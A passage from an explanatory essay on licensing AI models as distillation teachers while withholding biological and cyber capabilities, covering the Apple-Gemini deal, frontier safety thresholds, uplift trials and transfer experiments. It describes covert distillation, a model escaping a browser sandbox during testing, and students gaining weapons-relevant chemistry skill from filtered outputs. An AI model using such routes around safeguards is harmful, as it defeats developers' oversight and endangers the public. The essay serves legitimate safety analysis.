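# Withholding Biological and Cyber Capabilities When Licensing an AI Model as a Teacher

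## What a teacher-access licence gives the customer

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs or internal computations of another, the teacher. The student usually has far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so it costs less to run and answers faster. It can perform nearly as well as the teacher on the tasks it was trained on. AI companies have distilled their own large models into small ones for years, and some also let customers do this through a service on a cloud platform or under a negotiated contract. A teacher-access licence is a contract that permits a customer to train its own model on the teacher's outputs or internal computations.

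Such a licence raises a safety problem that ordinary access does not. The most capable models have dual-use capabilities, which can serve both protective and harmful ends. A model that finds software vulnerabilities for a bank's security team can find them for an intruder, and knowledge that speeds up vaccine research may also speed up work on a pathogen. Developers manage this partly by training the model to refuse certain requests, and partly with external safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate models that label requests or outputs so that the system can block prohibited ones. A student model does not inherit these external safeguards. The *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that students can also keep strong coding abilities while learning little or none of the teacher's safety training.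 Adversarial distillation is done without the developer's permission, often through disguised accounts, but a developer that sells access to a teacher faces the same problem with its paying customers. It has to decide beforehand which biological and cyber abilities to withhold, and how far it can do so depends on what exactly it gives the customer.

### How a student learns from answers

Suppose a maker of heating systems receives 10,000 emails a year about faults and wants a small model to draft the replies. It sends each email to a large model, the teacher, and stores the reply. Each email and its reply become one training example for the small model.

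The firm then takes a small model and runs the pairs through it. For each email the training software computes how probable the small model finds the teacher's reply, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the parameters so that the probability goes up. If x is the email and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's reply, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

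where q is the probability that the student assigns to the next token. L falls as the student comes to expect what the teacher wrote. The firm keeps a few hundred emails out of training and checks the student's replies to those. If they are good enough, it can stop paying for the teacher. Nobody has written down a rule for telling a worn pump from a stuck valve. The student has absorbed something like one from the replies.

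### What a teacher can supply

A teacher model's final answers reveal less than anything else it can supply, and any customer who can query the model already receives them.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers usually hide the trace or display only a summary. A summary gives the student the gist (the boiler loses pressure overnight, so suspect a leak before the pump) without the calculations and dead ends. Training on the full trace and the answer together gives the student practice in producing all the written steps itself. This makes a large difference for a problem that takes twenty steps, because the answer alone doesn't show how to reach it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies typically obscure the full trace from users, and counts covert extraction of such traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial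 distillation.

Token probabilities come next. At every position in a reply the teacher assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the reader sees only the one that the system picked. After "the fault is most likely in the", the teacher might give 0.6 to "pump", 0.3 to "valve" and 0.1 to everything else. A student trained on the bare reply sees "pump". A student trained on the probabilities also sees that "valve" was a serious candidate, which the heating firm could otherwise work out only by asking about many similar faults. The training software in this case lowers

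D = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p is the teacher's probability for token v and q is the student's. D reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. Probabilities do not outrank traces in every case, though: the full trace of a hard proof probably teaches more than the probabilities behind a one-word answer.

Internal activations, or hidden states, are the numbers that the teacher's layers compute on the way to an output. A customer who has them can train the student to reproduce the teacher's intermediate computation as well as its result. This usually involves an added conversion step, because the student's layers are narrower. A developer that wants to withhold a subject can't screen activations with a text classifier, because they contain no text.

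The last form of access is to the weights, which are the teacher's parameters. Whoever holds them can generate everything described above for any prompt, without the developer seeing the prompt, and can also retrain the teacher.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a covert distiller normally gets only the teacher's outputs. Authorised distillation can also use the teacher's probability distribution or hidden states, so a licensed customer may receive a far richer training signal than a covert distiller could.

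### Ordinary access and platform services

Most business customers use a model through an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive text. The usual terms forbid customers from training a competing model on that text. The contract determines whether the heating firm's narrow student model would count as a competitor.

Platform distillation services are a controlled exception. One of the better documented is on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers. AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the customer picks a teacher and a student and uploads a file of prompts, with or without some sample answers of its own. Bedrock runs the prompts through the teacher and may also generate similar prompts to widen the set, up to a maximum of 15,000 prompt-response pairs. It then splits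 the data into training and validation parts and fine-tunes the student (trains the existing model further) on the training part. A customer that has already been using the teacher can instead point Bedrock to its logs of past responses. Only the customer can use the finished student.

But the student stays on Bedrock, which trains, evaluates and hosts it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now available in preview* (2024). The choice of models is also narrow. AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* lists fixed pairs. For instance, Amazon's Nova Premier can teach three smaller Nova models, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can teach four smaller Llamas. The Llama teachers are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, so Bedrock mainly makes them easier to use rather than controlling access to them. AWS adds that distillation is "not currently available"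 for models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and that it has no confirmed date for restoring it, but gives no reason.

OpenAI is winding down parts of a comparable service, its distillation suite. The suite combined Stored Completions, which saves a large model's inputs and outputs as training data, with fine-tuning and a testing tool named Evals. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing evaluations become read-only on 31 October 2026 and Evals shuts down on 30 November. OpenAI also plans to restrict the self-serve creation of fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. Microsoft brought the same design to Azure OpenAI Service, through which it hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers. *Code First Distillation with Stored Completions in Azure OpenAI Service* (Rouzbahman, 2025) announced a public preview of the programming tools for Microsoft's version, but this launch announcement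 does not establish what Microsoft offers in late 2026.

A platform service is useful for safety because the whole process happens on the provider's systems. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, holds the prompts, the teacher's responses and the student, so Amazon could in principle inspect any of them for a prohibited subject and could switch the student off. However, the AWS guide to the procedure describes no screening for biology or cyber subjects.

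### Apple and Google

A negotiated deal can go much further. The main public example is Apple's agreement with Google, about which the two companies have disclosed little.

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement on 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026). The next Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and the other AI features on Apple's devices, would be "based on" Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The companies promised to maintain Apple's privacy standards and gave no terms on misuse. Apple declined to comment on the terms of the deal, according to a CNBC report quoted on Daring Fireball (2026). Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeated the agency's earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Ten months later, Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to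 App Developers* (2026) still described the full value as undisclosed and traced a widely cited figure of $5 billion to one analyst's estimate.

The document may not be a licence. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* relays a Financial Times report that the companies structured the deal as a cloud-computing contract. Whatever its label, the contract functions as a teacher-access licence if it lets Apple train its own models on Gemini.

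Lessin, Efrati and Woo (2026) gave the most detailed account of Apple's access in March, in The Information's *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model*. They had already reported that Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini. They now cited one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, who said that Apple has "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities" and can use it to produce smaller models, either for specific tasks or to run on Apple's devices. Gruber (2026), a long-time commentator on Apple, found this level of access unsurprising, since Apple evidently had the right to run Gemini-based models in its own data centres.

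Other outlets reported more of the column. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* described Apple asking Gemini to perform tasks and explain its reasoning, then feeding the answers and reasoning to smaller models. It added that Apple can edit Gemini to suit its needs. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* also describes using answers and chain of thought as training data. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* reports that the student can also learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations, which can work better than imitating its answers. All three rely on the same column, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also blur the distinction between training on written reasoning and training on internal computations, which matters to the seller. Written reasoning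 is text that Google could filter by subject before handing it over, but training on internal computations requires activations or the weights, which a text filter would not affect. "Complete access" suggests that Apple can train on internal computations but does not prove it, because a model can run in a customer's building without the customer's engineers being able to copy its parameters.

Apple has since confirmed part of this. On 8 June 2026 Amar Subramanya, its vice president for AI, told journalists that four of the five new models were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). AppleInsider (2026) gave a matching account. "Outputs" certainly covers final answers and may cover reasoning traces, but it is a weak basis for any claim about activations or weights. The remark did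 not cover the fifth and most capable model, AFM Cloud Pro, whose quality Subramanya described as "similar to Gemini frontier models". Expansión's *No es Gemini* (2026) reported that in October Apple repeated to the press that the new Siri "is not Gemini", while explaining that it used Gemini's underlying technology to train and develop its own models.

The technical overview that Apple published in June mentions neither Gemini nor distillation. Apple describes the five models in it as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and lists synthetic data among its training material without naming the source. Apple also describes its own safeguards: a taxonomy of sensitive content, guardrail models for different languages, and red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It does not say whether Google required any of these measures. The agreement's safety terms are not public,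 and no public source shows whether Google withheld any biological or cyber outputs or asked Apple to test the student models for such abilities.

The question may not be pressing for most of Apple's models. The two on-device models have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and the larger one uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Models of that size built for dictation and everyday app tasks are unlikely to give serious help with a weapon. AFM Cloud Pro is a harder case because Apple built it for complex reasoning and using software tools, and claims its quality is near the frontier.

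Deals of this type also fall outside the industry's own categories of distillation. A Frontier Model Forum brief defines authorised distillation as distillation within a company, or from an open-source model under a permissive licence. Apple's use of Gemini is neither, and it is not adversarial in the Forum's sense because Google agreed to it. The brief does acknowledge that developers may authorise distillation in select cases. One of its examples is adapting models to specialised domains such as the life sciences, which is close to the case where a biological exclusion would matter most. But its definition does not cover commercial licensing, and it sets out no safeguards for such deals.

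### Why a student differs from ordinary access

When a hosted model refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, the refusal covers only that conversation, but the developer still controls later use of the model. It can log the attempt, suspend the account, tighten the classifier overnight or retire the model. A student model that the customer trains is a lasting copy of some of the teacher's abilities, and later improvements to the teacher's safeguards do not reach it.

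How much control remains over a student model depends on where it runs. On Bedrock, the platform's operator still has that control. Apple's models are at the other end of the range. Apple told Expansión that about 60 percent of Apple Intelligence requests run on the user's own device, and Observer notes that app developers can call the on-device model even when the device is offline. Google cannot monitor use of the model on an offline phone. AFM Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, but MacRumors reported that Apple required a configuration that keeps the contents of its servers unreadable, and Apple states that it shares user data with nobody and cannot see it itself. This is good for users' privacy, but it also means that Google can host a student of its own teacher without being able to see what people ask it.

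Withdrawing capabilities from the customer is no easier. In *Siri AI*, Nachez contrasts depending on another company's model during training with depending on it for every request, and describes the first as temporary and reversible because the customer can choose a different teacher for its next generation of models. That appeals to the customer. For the developer, cutting off access is the strongest sanction against an ordinary API customer, but against a teacher-access customer it stops only future training. The existing student keeps working unless the contract requires the customer to delete it and the customer complies.

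## How developers decide which capabilities to withhold

Before training starts, a developer that sells teacher access has to decide which capabilities to withhold, because it can't remove an ability from a student that the customer already holds. No known public teacher licence contains a biological or cyber exclusion. But the large developers publish the policies they use to decide whether their own models are safe to release, and a licensor can borrow most of the reasoning. The licensor names a threat, tests whether the teacher would help with it, compares the teacher with tools people already have, estimates how much of the ability a student would keep, and then asks what legitimate customers would lose.

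### Naming the threat

Biology and hacking are too broad to exclude entirely, because a drug company needs nearly all of biology and a bank's security team needs nearly all of hacking. In the thesis *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should start by describing the person they are worried about, which they too often fail to do. Zhang proposes six attributes for this description: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A lone graduate with a few months to spare and a state laboratory need very different help, so a model that makes a large difference to the graduate may add nothing for the laboratory.

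The customer for a teacher licence is rarely the person who would misuse the model. The developer can check that the buyer is a real company with a real product, but this does little to stop an employee from copying the student model's weights or someone from misusing the customer's product. When deciding which capabilities to withhold, the developer therefore has to consider what such people could do with the student model.

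A developer also has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, reserves its closest tracking for dangers that meet five tests. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and the ability must be measurable. The outcome must be severe, it must have been impossible to achieve with the tools of 2021, and its damage must be immediate or irreparable. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from one incident. An attack on a payment network could meet the second threshold and fall well short of the first. The lower threshold seems better for a licence,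 since a mistake is so hard to correct.

### The published thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for both biological and cyber capabilities. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

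| OpenAI threshold | What the model must be able to do | Recent model placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026) |
| Biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention | None announced |
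| Cyber, High | Automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal | GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) |

On 1 September, OpenAI rated its main model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model to reach that level. Two specialised models followed. GPT-Rosalind-6, built for biology and drug development, is rated High in biology and Critical in cyber, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber finds and exploits security flaws for a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with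 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

A Critical rating does not require OpenAI to withhold an ability permanently. The 2025 text required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections, judged them sufficient and released the model with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The text may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it, though the September decision on Astra still used the same two conditions for Critical.

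Anthropic has set similar biological thresholds. The lower one concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. The upper one, as worded until early 2026, concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the upper threshold. It added that a clear answer might soon be difficult or impossible to get. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold at the time, but the company later withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's cyber abilities.

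Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the biological level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber level applies the same test to high-impact attacks. Reaching a lower alert threshold prompts a closer look. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold but neither critical level.

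These definitions help a licensor identify which areas to examine, but not exactly which capabilities to withhold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Two careful people could therefore apply the same policy to the same teacher and exclude different capabilities. The scores cover only written commitments, so companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

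### Testing the teacher

A developer can underestimate a model's capabilities by testing a version that refuses questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have exactly the same weights and differ only in what they will answer and who may use them. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Infobae reports, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%. Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind 78.3%, based on the most frequent of 32 answers to each question. To estimate how much safety training might be lowering the score, OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct and got 85.0%, which is above the 80% it treats as a sign of High capability.

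A customer who trains on a teacher's internals, or gets around its refusals, can draw on abilities the teacher would normally refuse to use. The capability rating that matters for a licence is therefore that of the weights. OpenAI's policy already takes a similar approach. It calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It also calls for tests that match the access an attacker would have, including retraining if the weights will be public. The equivalent for a licence would be to train a trial student model on the teacher and test the student.

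Zhang sorts misuse tests into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the other tools that person has. In practice, a licensor will see results from three kinds of test. Knowledge tests show whether the model can supply correct information, uplift trials show whether people do better with the model than without it, and attack simulations show whether the model can carry out an attack by itself.

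In biology the gap between the first two is wide. Hong and colleagues measured it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, 5.2% of the novices with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those who relied on the internet, or about four people against five. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but no single difference was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

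This trial is the best evidence available on novices in the lab, and it counts against the claim that a model of that period could give a beginner a virologist's skills. It supports little beyond that. The range of estimated effects includes both a slight hindrance and a more than doubled chance of success, and so few people finished the sequence that the trial was unlikely to have detected a moderate effect on completion. The models tested are also more than a year old. For a licence signed in late 2026, the trial mainly shows that high scores on biology questions don't establish practical uplift.

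Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones, because testers can build a real computer network in a laboratory and have the model attack it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. With a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single run, which used more computing, reached step 22. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows that a model can chain many steps together against a weakly defended system, but not that it would get through a well-defended one unnoticed.

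OpenAI went further in testing Astra, partly because older tests were no longer informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. During that test, Astra found and exploited two other, previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. These results are close to the attacks that developers fear, and outsiders can eventually check some of them because the software's maintainers have to fix the flaws.

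David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In its governance framework, OpenAI appears to hold nearly the opposite view, that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. Both views can be right, because a model that fails an easy exam after a serious attempt to help it probably lacks the harder skill, while a model that passes may still lack it. Krueger worries that the attempt may not have been serious enough, and OpenAI accepts that possibility by treating every measured result as a lower bound on the model's ability. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has at times acted as though the model had, and a licensor has even more reason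 to do so.

### What open models already offer

According to the substitution argument, withholding a capability is useful only if the people denied it can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Once an open-weight model has the capability, a developer gains little by excluding it from a licence, and the developer's customers lose it needlessly. Risk analysts call the danger that a particular model adds to what already exists its marginal risk.

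The argument depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year by Epoch AI, a research institute. If that estimate holds for the withheld ability and a developer licenses a teacher four months after its release, open models will match the ability two to eight months after signature, so withholding it delays access by that long. In software, a delay of a few months can be valuable. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, its maker, has begun to release fixes. Attackers can't use a later open model to exploit the repaired flaws in an updated browser.

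But the lag of six months to a year is an average over many abilities. The lag in exploit development could be shorter or longer, and a lag in cyber can't be used to estimate one in biology. Researchers can measure the cyber lag by running open and closed models through the same simulated attack. For biology they mostly have question tests, which suggest hardly any lag. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with its closed model o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower, and two leading Chinese open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

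These scores don't show that biological exclusions were already pointless in 2025. The novice trial found little practical benefit from models of the same generation, which suggests that good answers were not enough to produce good laboratory work. Equal answers therefore don't prove that open models help equally with the whole task. A stronger teacher might supply what the 2025 models lacked, such as the ability to recognise from a vague description why an experiment failed, and open models might take weeks or years to match it. Nobody has published a measurement that settles this.

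Models also have to be tested under the same conditions for a comparison to be fair. On 30 October, OpenAI lowered Astra's score on a biology test run by the evaluator SecureBio from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, Astra had web search switched on in the original run, while the models it was compared with did not. The 2.4-point correction is small, but it is twice the gap between gpt-oss-120b and o3.

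The choice of baseline can matter more than any of these details. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so it stays fixed as other models improve, whereas a baseline of today's open models changes with each new release. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards after another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that the change adds no meaningful risk overall, announces the change publicly and remains more protective than the other developer.

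A licensor could adopt a version of this for its exclusions. It would compare the teacher with a named open model on the same test, under the same conditions, and drop the exclusion only if the open model can do the actual task. The developer's own licence can also shorten the lag. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an Anthropic statement in July 2026 that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. A licence would have much the same effect if the student's owner later published its weights.

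### What the student would keep

A teacher model with dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pass them on to its student. A small model trained to sort insurance claims will not gain expertise in virology just because its teacher had it. How much a student picks up from harmless-looking outputs has to be determined by experiment, and some results have been surprising. Until the developer has tested a trial student, it should assume that the student keeps whatever its size and training data allow.

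The published policies give little guidance on licensing a model as a teacher. OpenAI's policy covers models that OpenAI distils. If the original model was rated below High capability, the smaller one ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. The policy doesn't cover a teacher rated High or Critical that trains a student someone else will own. OpenAI requires a new assessment when it changes the conditions of a release so much that the old assessment no longer applies, and it gives fine-tuning and the release of weights as examples. Selling teacher access would seem to qualify, but the policy doesn't mention it. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies also have no known rule for students trained by customers.

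The omission matters because many of the safeguards that make a Critical model acceptable stay with the developer. OpenAI describes several layers of protection in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and says it judges whether together they suit the model's abilities and the access it gives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encrypted copies of the model and monitoring of all its tool use, even inside the company. These protections don't carry over to a student model, so the rating "Critical, with sufficient safeguards" is very little help in judging whether the same abilities would be acceptable in one.

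### Lost legitimate use, and the dispute over who benefits

Excluding a subject does more harm when many people have legitimate uses for it. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, correctly answered 99% of the safe biology prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. A developer can evidently block a good deal of dangerous material without affecting ordinary biology. Legitimate users lose the most on questions that a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both ask.

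Comparing the two OpenAI models with identical weights gives a rough idea of those losses. Astra's refusal rate on the hazardous-knowledge questions was about 20 percentage points higher than Rosalind's, and OpenAI evidently thought approved laboratories should get those answers. A working biologist would run into refusals much less often, because the questions were chosen to test risky knowledge. But a biologist who does run into them may be developing a countermeasure. Rosalind's users also have a lot to gain from a strong model. OpenAI reports that it succeeded on 61.3% of tasks contributed by practising scientists, up from 44.0% for the previous version.

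Most cyber work falls in the middle ground. A security team has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and it often has to show that an attacker could exploit the flaw before anyone will pay for the repair. OpenAI conceded before Astra's release that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and would sometimes block legitimate defensive work. When a hosted model blocks a task by mistake, the user can rephrase the request or appeal, but neither option helps the owner of a student model that never learned the skill.

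Whether a developer should accept these losses depends partly on whether a widely available ability helps attackers or defenders more. The two sides debated this publicly in July 2026. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They said open models would give many teams that ability, which they could use to find and repair flaws, while relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also acknowledged that nobody can recall weights after release.

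Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. His main example was biology. He wrote that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case, and he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. He did not claim to have proved this, and wanted rigorous testing before release to settle it.

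Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories build on open ones or rent out the computers that run them. They are also talking partly about different things. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender can use the attacker's own tool to find the flaw first and a vendor can send the repair to millions of machines within days. In biology, a laboratory that identifies a dangerous modification still has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade people to take it. On that narrower point Amodei has the better argument, although "quickly" and "widely available" remain assumptions about future models, as the novice trial showed.

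The letter's case is also weaker in cyber than it sounds. Zhang notes that defenders have to cover every route because an attacker needs only one working exploit, and that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust in the systems most worth attacking. Experts in an early poll leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Many hospitals and water companies install updates months late. So broad access probably helps a well-staffed software company and may hurt an organisation that learns of a flaw only when someone exploits it. A licensor knows which sort of customer it is selling to, so it can act on that distinction.

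### Three abilities compared

The table below scores three abilities, described only in general terms, on these considerations from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are illustrative and come from judgement rather than measurement. Severity is how much harm could result if the wrong person had the ability. Separability is how easily a developer could leave the ability out without damaging related skills.

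| Ability (illustrative scores) | Severity | Advantage over open models | Legitimate demand | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine immunology | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Finding flaws in a customer's own code | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Making a pathogen more dangerous | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

One simple way to combine the first three columns is to multiply severity by advantage and divide by demand. Vaccine immunology scores 0.8 (2 × 2 ÷ 5), finding flaws scores 2.4 (4 × 3 ÷ 5), and making a pathogen more dangerous scores 20 (5 × 4 ÷ 1). The developer would license the first and withhold the last.

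The pathogen work would still score higher than the cyber ability under fairly different estimates. If open models caught up on the pathogen work, its advantage score would fall from 4 to 1 and its total to 5, still twice that of the cyber ability. If the developer also decided that biodefence laboratories raised legitimate demand from 1 to 2, the total would drop to 2.5, the same as the cyber ability's. The formula would then give a possible pandemic and a possible data breach the same score, which is a flaw. Most developers would sensibly add a rule that the highest severity score justifies an exclusion by itself, regardless of what open models can do.

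Finding flaws in one's own code is the hard case because demand and potential harm are both very high, and the model cannot reliably determine whose code it is reading. A developer might license the discovery and repair of flaws but withhold the construction of working exploits. These tasks are closely linked, since customers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber use a single model to find a flaw, test how an attacker could exploit it, and fix it. This is why the capability scores 1 for separability. The score of 3 for pathogen work is much less certain because it depends on how much a student model can learn about a forbidden subject from answers to permitted questions.

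## What a student learns from permitted outputs

Excluding a topic from a licence keeps it out of the teacher's outputs, but a developer that does this to withhold a dangerous capability also assumes that the student has no other source for it. The developer can read the outputs to check that they never discuss, for example, how to exploit a software flaw. Whether the finished student can exploit one also depends on what it works out from the rest of its training data and on what it knew before the licence began.

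A student can gain an ability by learning specific facts or general skills such as coding and scientific reasoning. Under some conditions, it also picks up its teacher's traits from data that looks unrelated to them. Excluding a topic from the teacher's outputs should block most of the facts but far fewer of the skills. It may not block traits at all, although traits transfer well only between closely related models.

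### Specific facts

If the heating firm's teacher never mentions a valve's part number, the student can't deduce it from emails about other valves. The same should hold for an arbitrary detail in biology, such as the result of an unpublished experiment.

The exclusion achieves nothing, however, if the student already has the fact. Customers usually start from a model already trained on a large part of the public internet, which may include a detail from an old journal article. For the same reason, training the teacher without the knowledge doesn't guarantee that the student will lack it. A student that has learned enough chemistry may also be able to infer facts it was never taught, as a good chemist can estimate a workable temperature for a reaction she has never run.

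In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the pure case, using knowledge that only the teacher could have. They randomly generated a small neural network that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The researchers threw out any text that contained digits or words connected with the task, and trained a student on the rest. The student learned to reply in the right format, with four numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation in the correct answers, while the teacher's explained 92%.

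Another student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, with the same filter applied. It did better, and its predictions explained 38% of the variation. A simple linear formula fitted to the correct answers explains 27%, so this student had learned part of the rule from word lists that contained no mention of it. Two more random networks gave similar but weaker effects.

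The student's failure with plain text is reassuring for a licensor, because the student had the advantage of starting as a copy of the same model as the teacher. Its success with probabilities is a reason to be careful about selling them, because a text filter can remove forbidden words from a probability table and still leave traces of the forbidden knowledge in the remaining numbers.

### Dangerous skills from harmless chemistry

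Skills are harder to contain. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested whether students could get better at chemical-weapons tasks by studying only harmless chemistry. The teacher was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the students were four open-weight models in versions that no longer refused requests. The researchers took well-known organic (carbon-based) compounds, removed those with a likely weapons use, and had the teacher explain how to make the rest. Each student trained on the explanations and then attempted eight weapons tasks taken from earlier research on safeguards.

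The researchers measured how much of the gap between student and teacher the training had closed:

share recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the student's score before training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the teacher's score with its refusals removed. If a student rose from 2 points to 2.8 and the teacher scored 4, the student would have recovered 40% of the gap.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8%, the most of the four students, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. Students that trained on chemistry textbooks, or on answers they had written themselves, improved little or got worse. So the students learned something from the teacher's answers that they did not learn from practice or public textbooks.

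Exclusion still helps. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on two sets of answers, one about chemical weapons and one about harmless organic synthesis. The weapons set recovered 50.9% of the gap and the harmless set 33.7%, so leaving out the dangerous subject removed about a third of the gain. It might remove more in practice, because the researchers had deleted from the weapons set every mention of the chemicals in the eight test tasks, and a real customer with unrestricted access could ask about them directly.

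The same student also trained on subjects further from the target:

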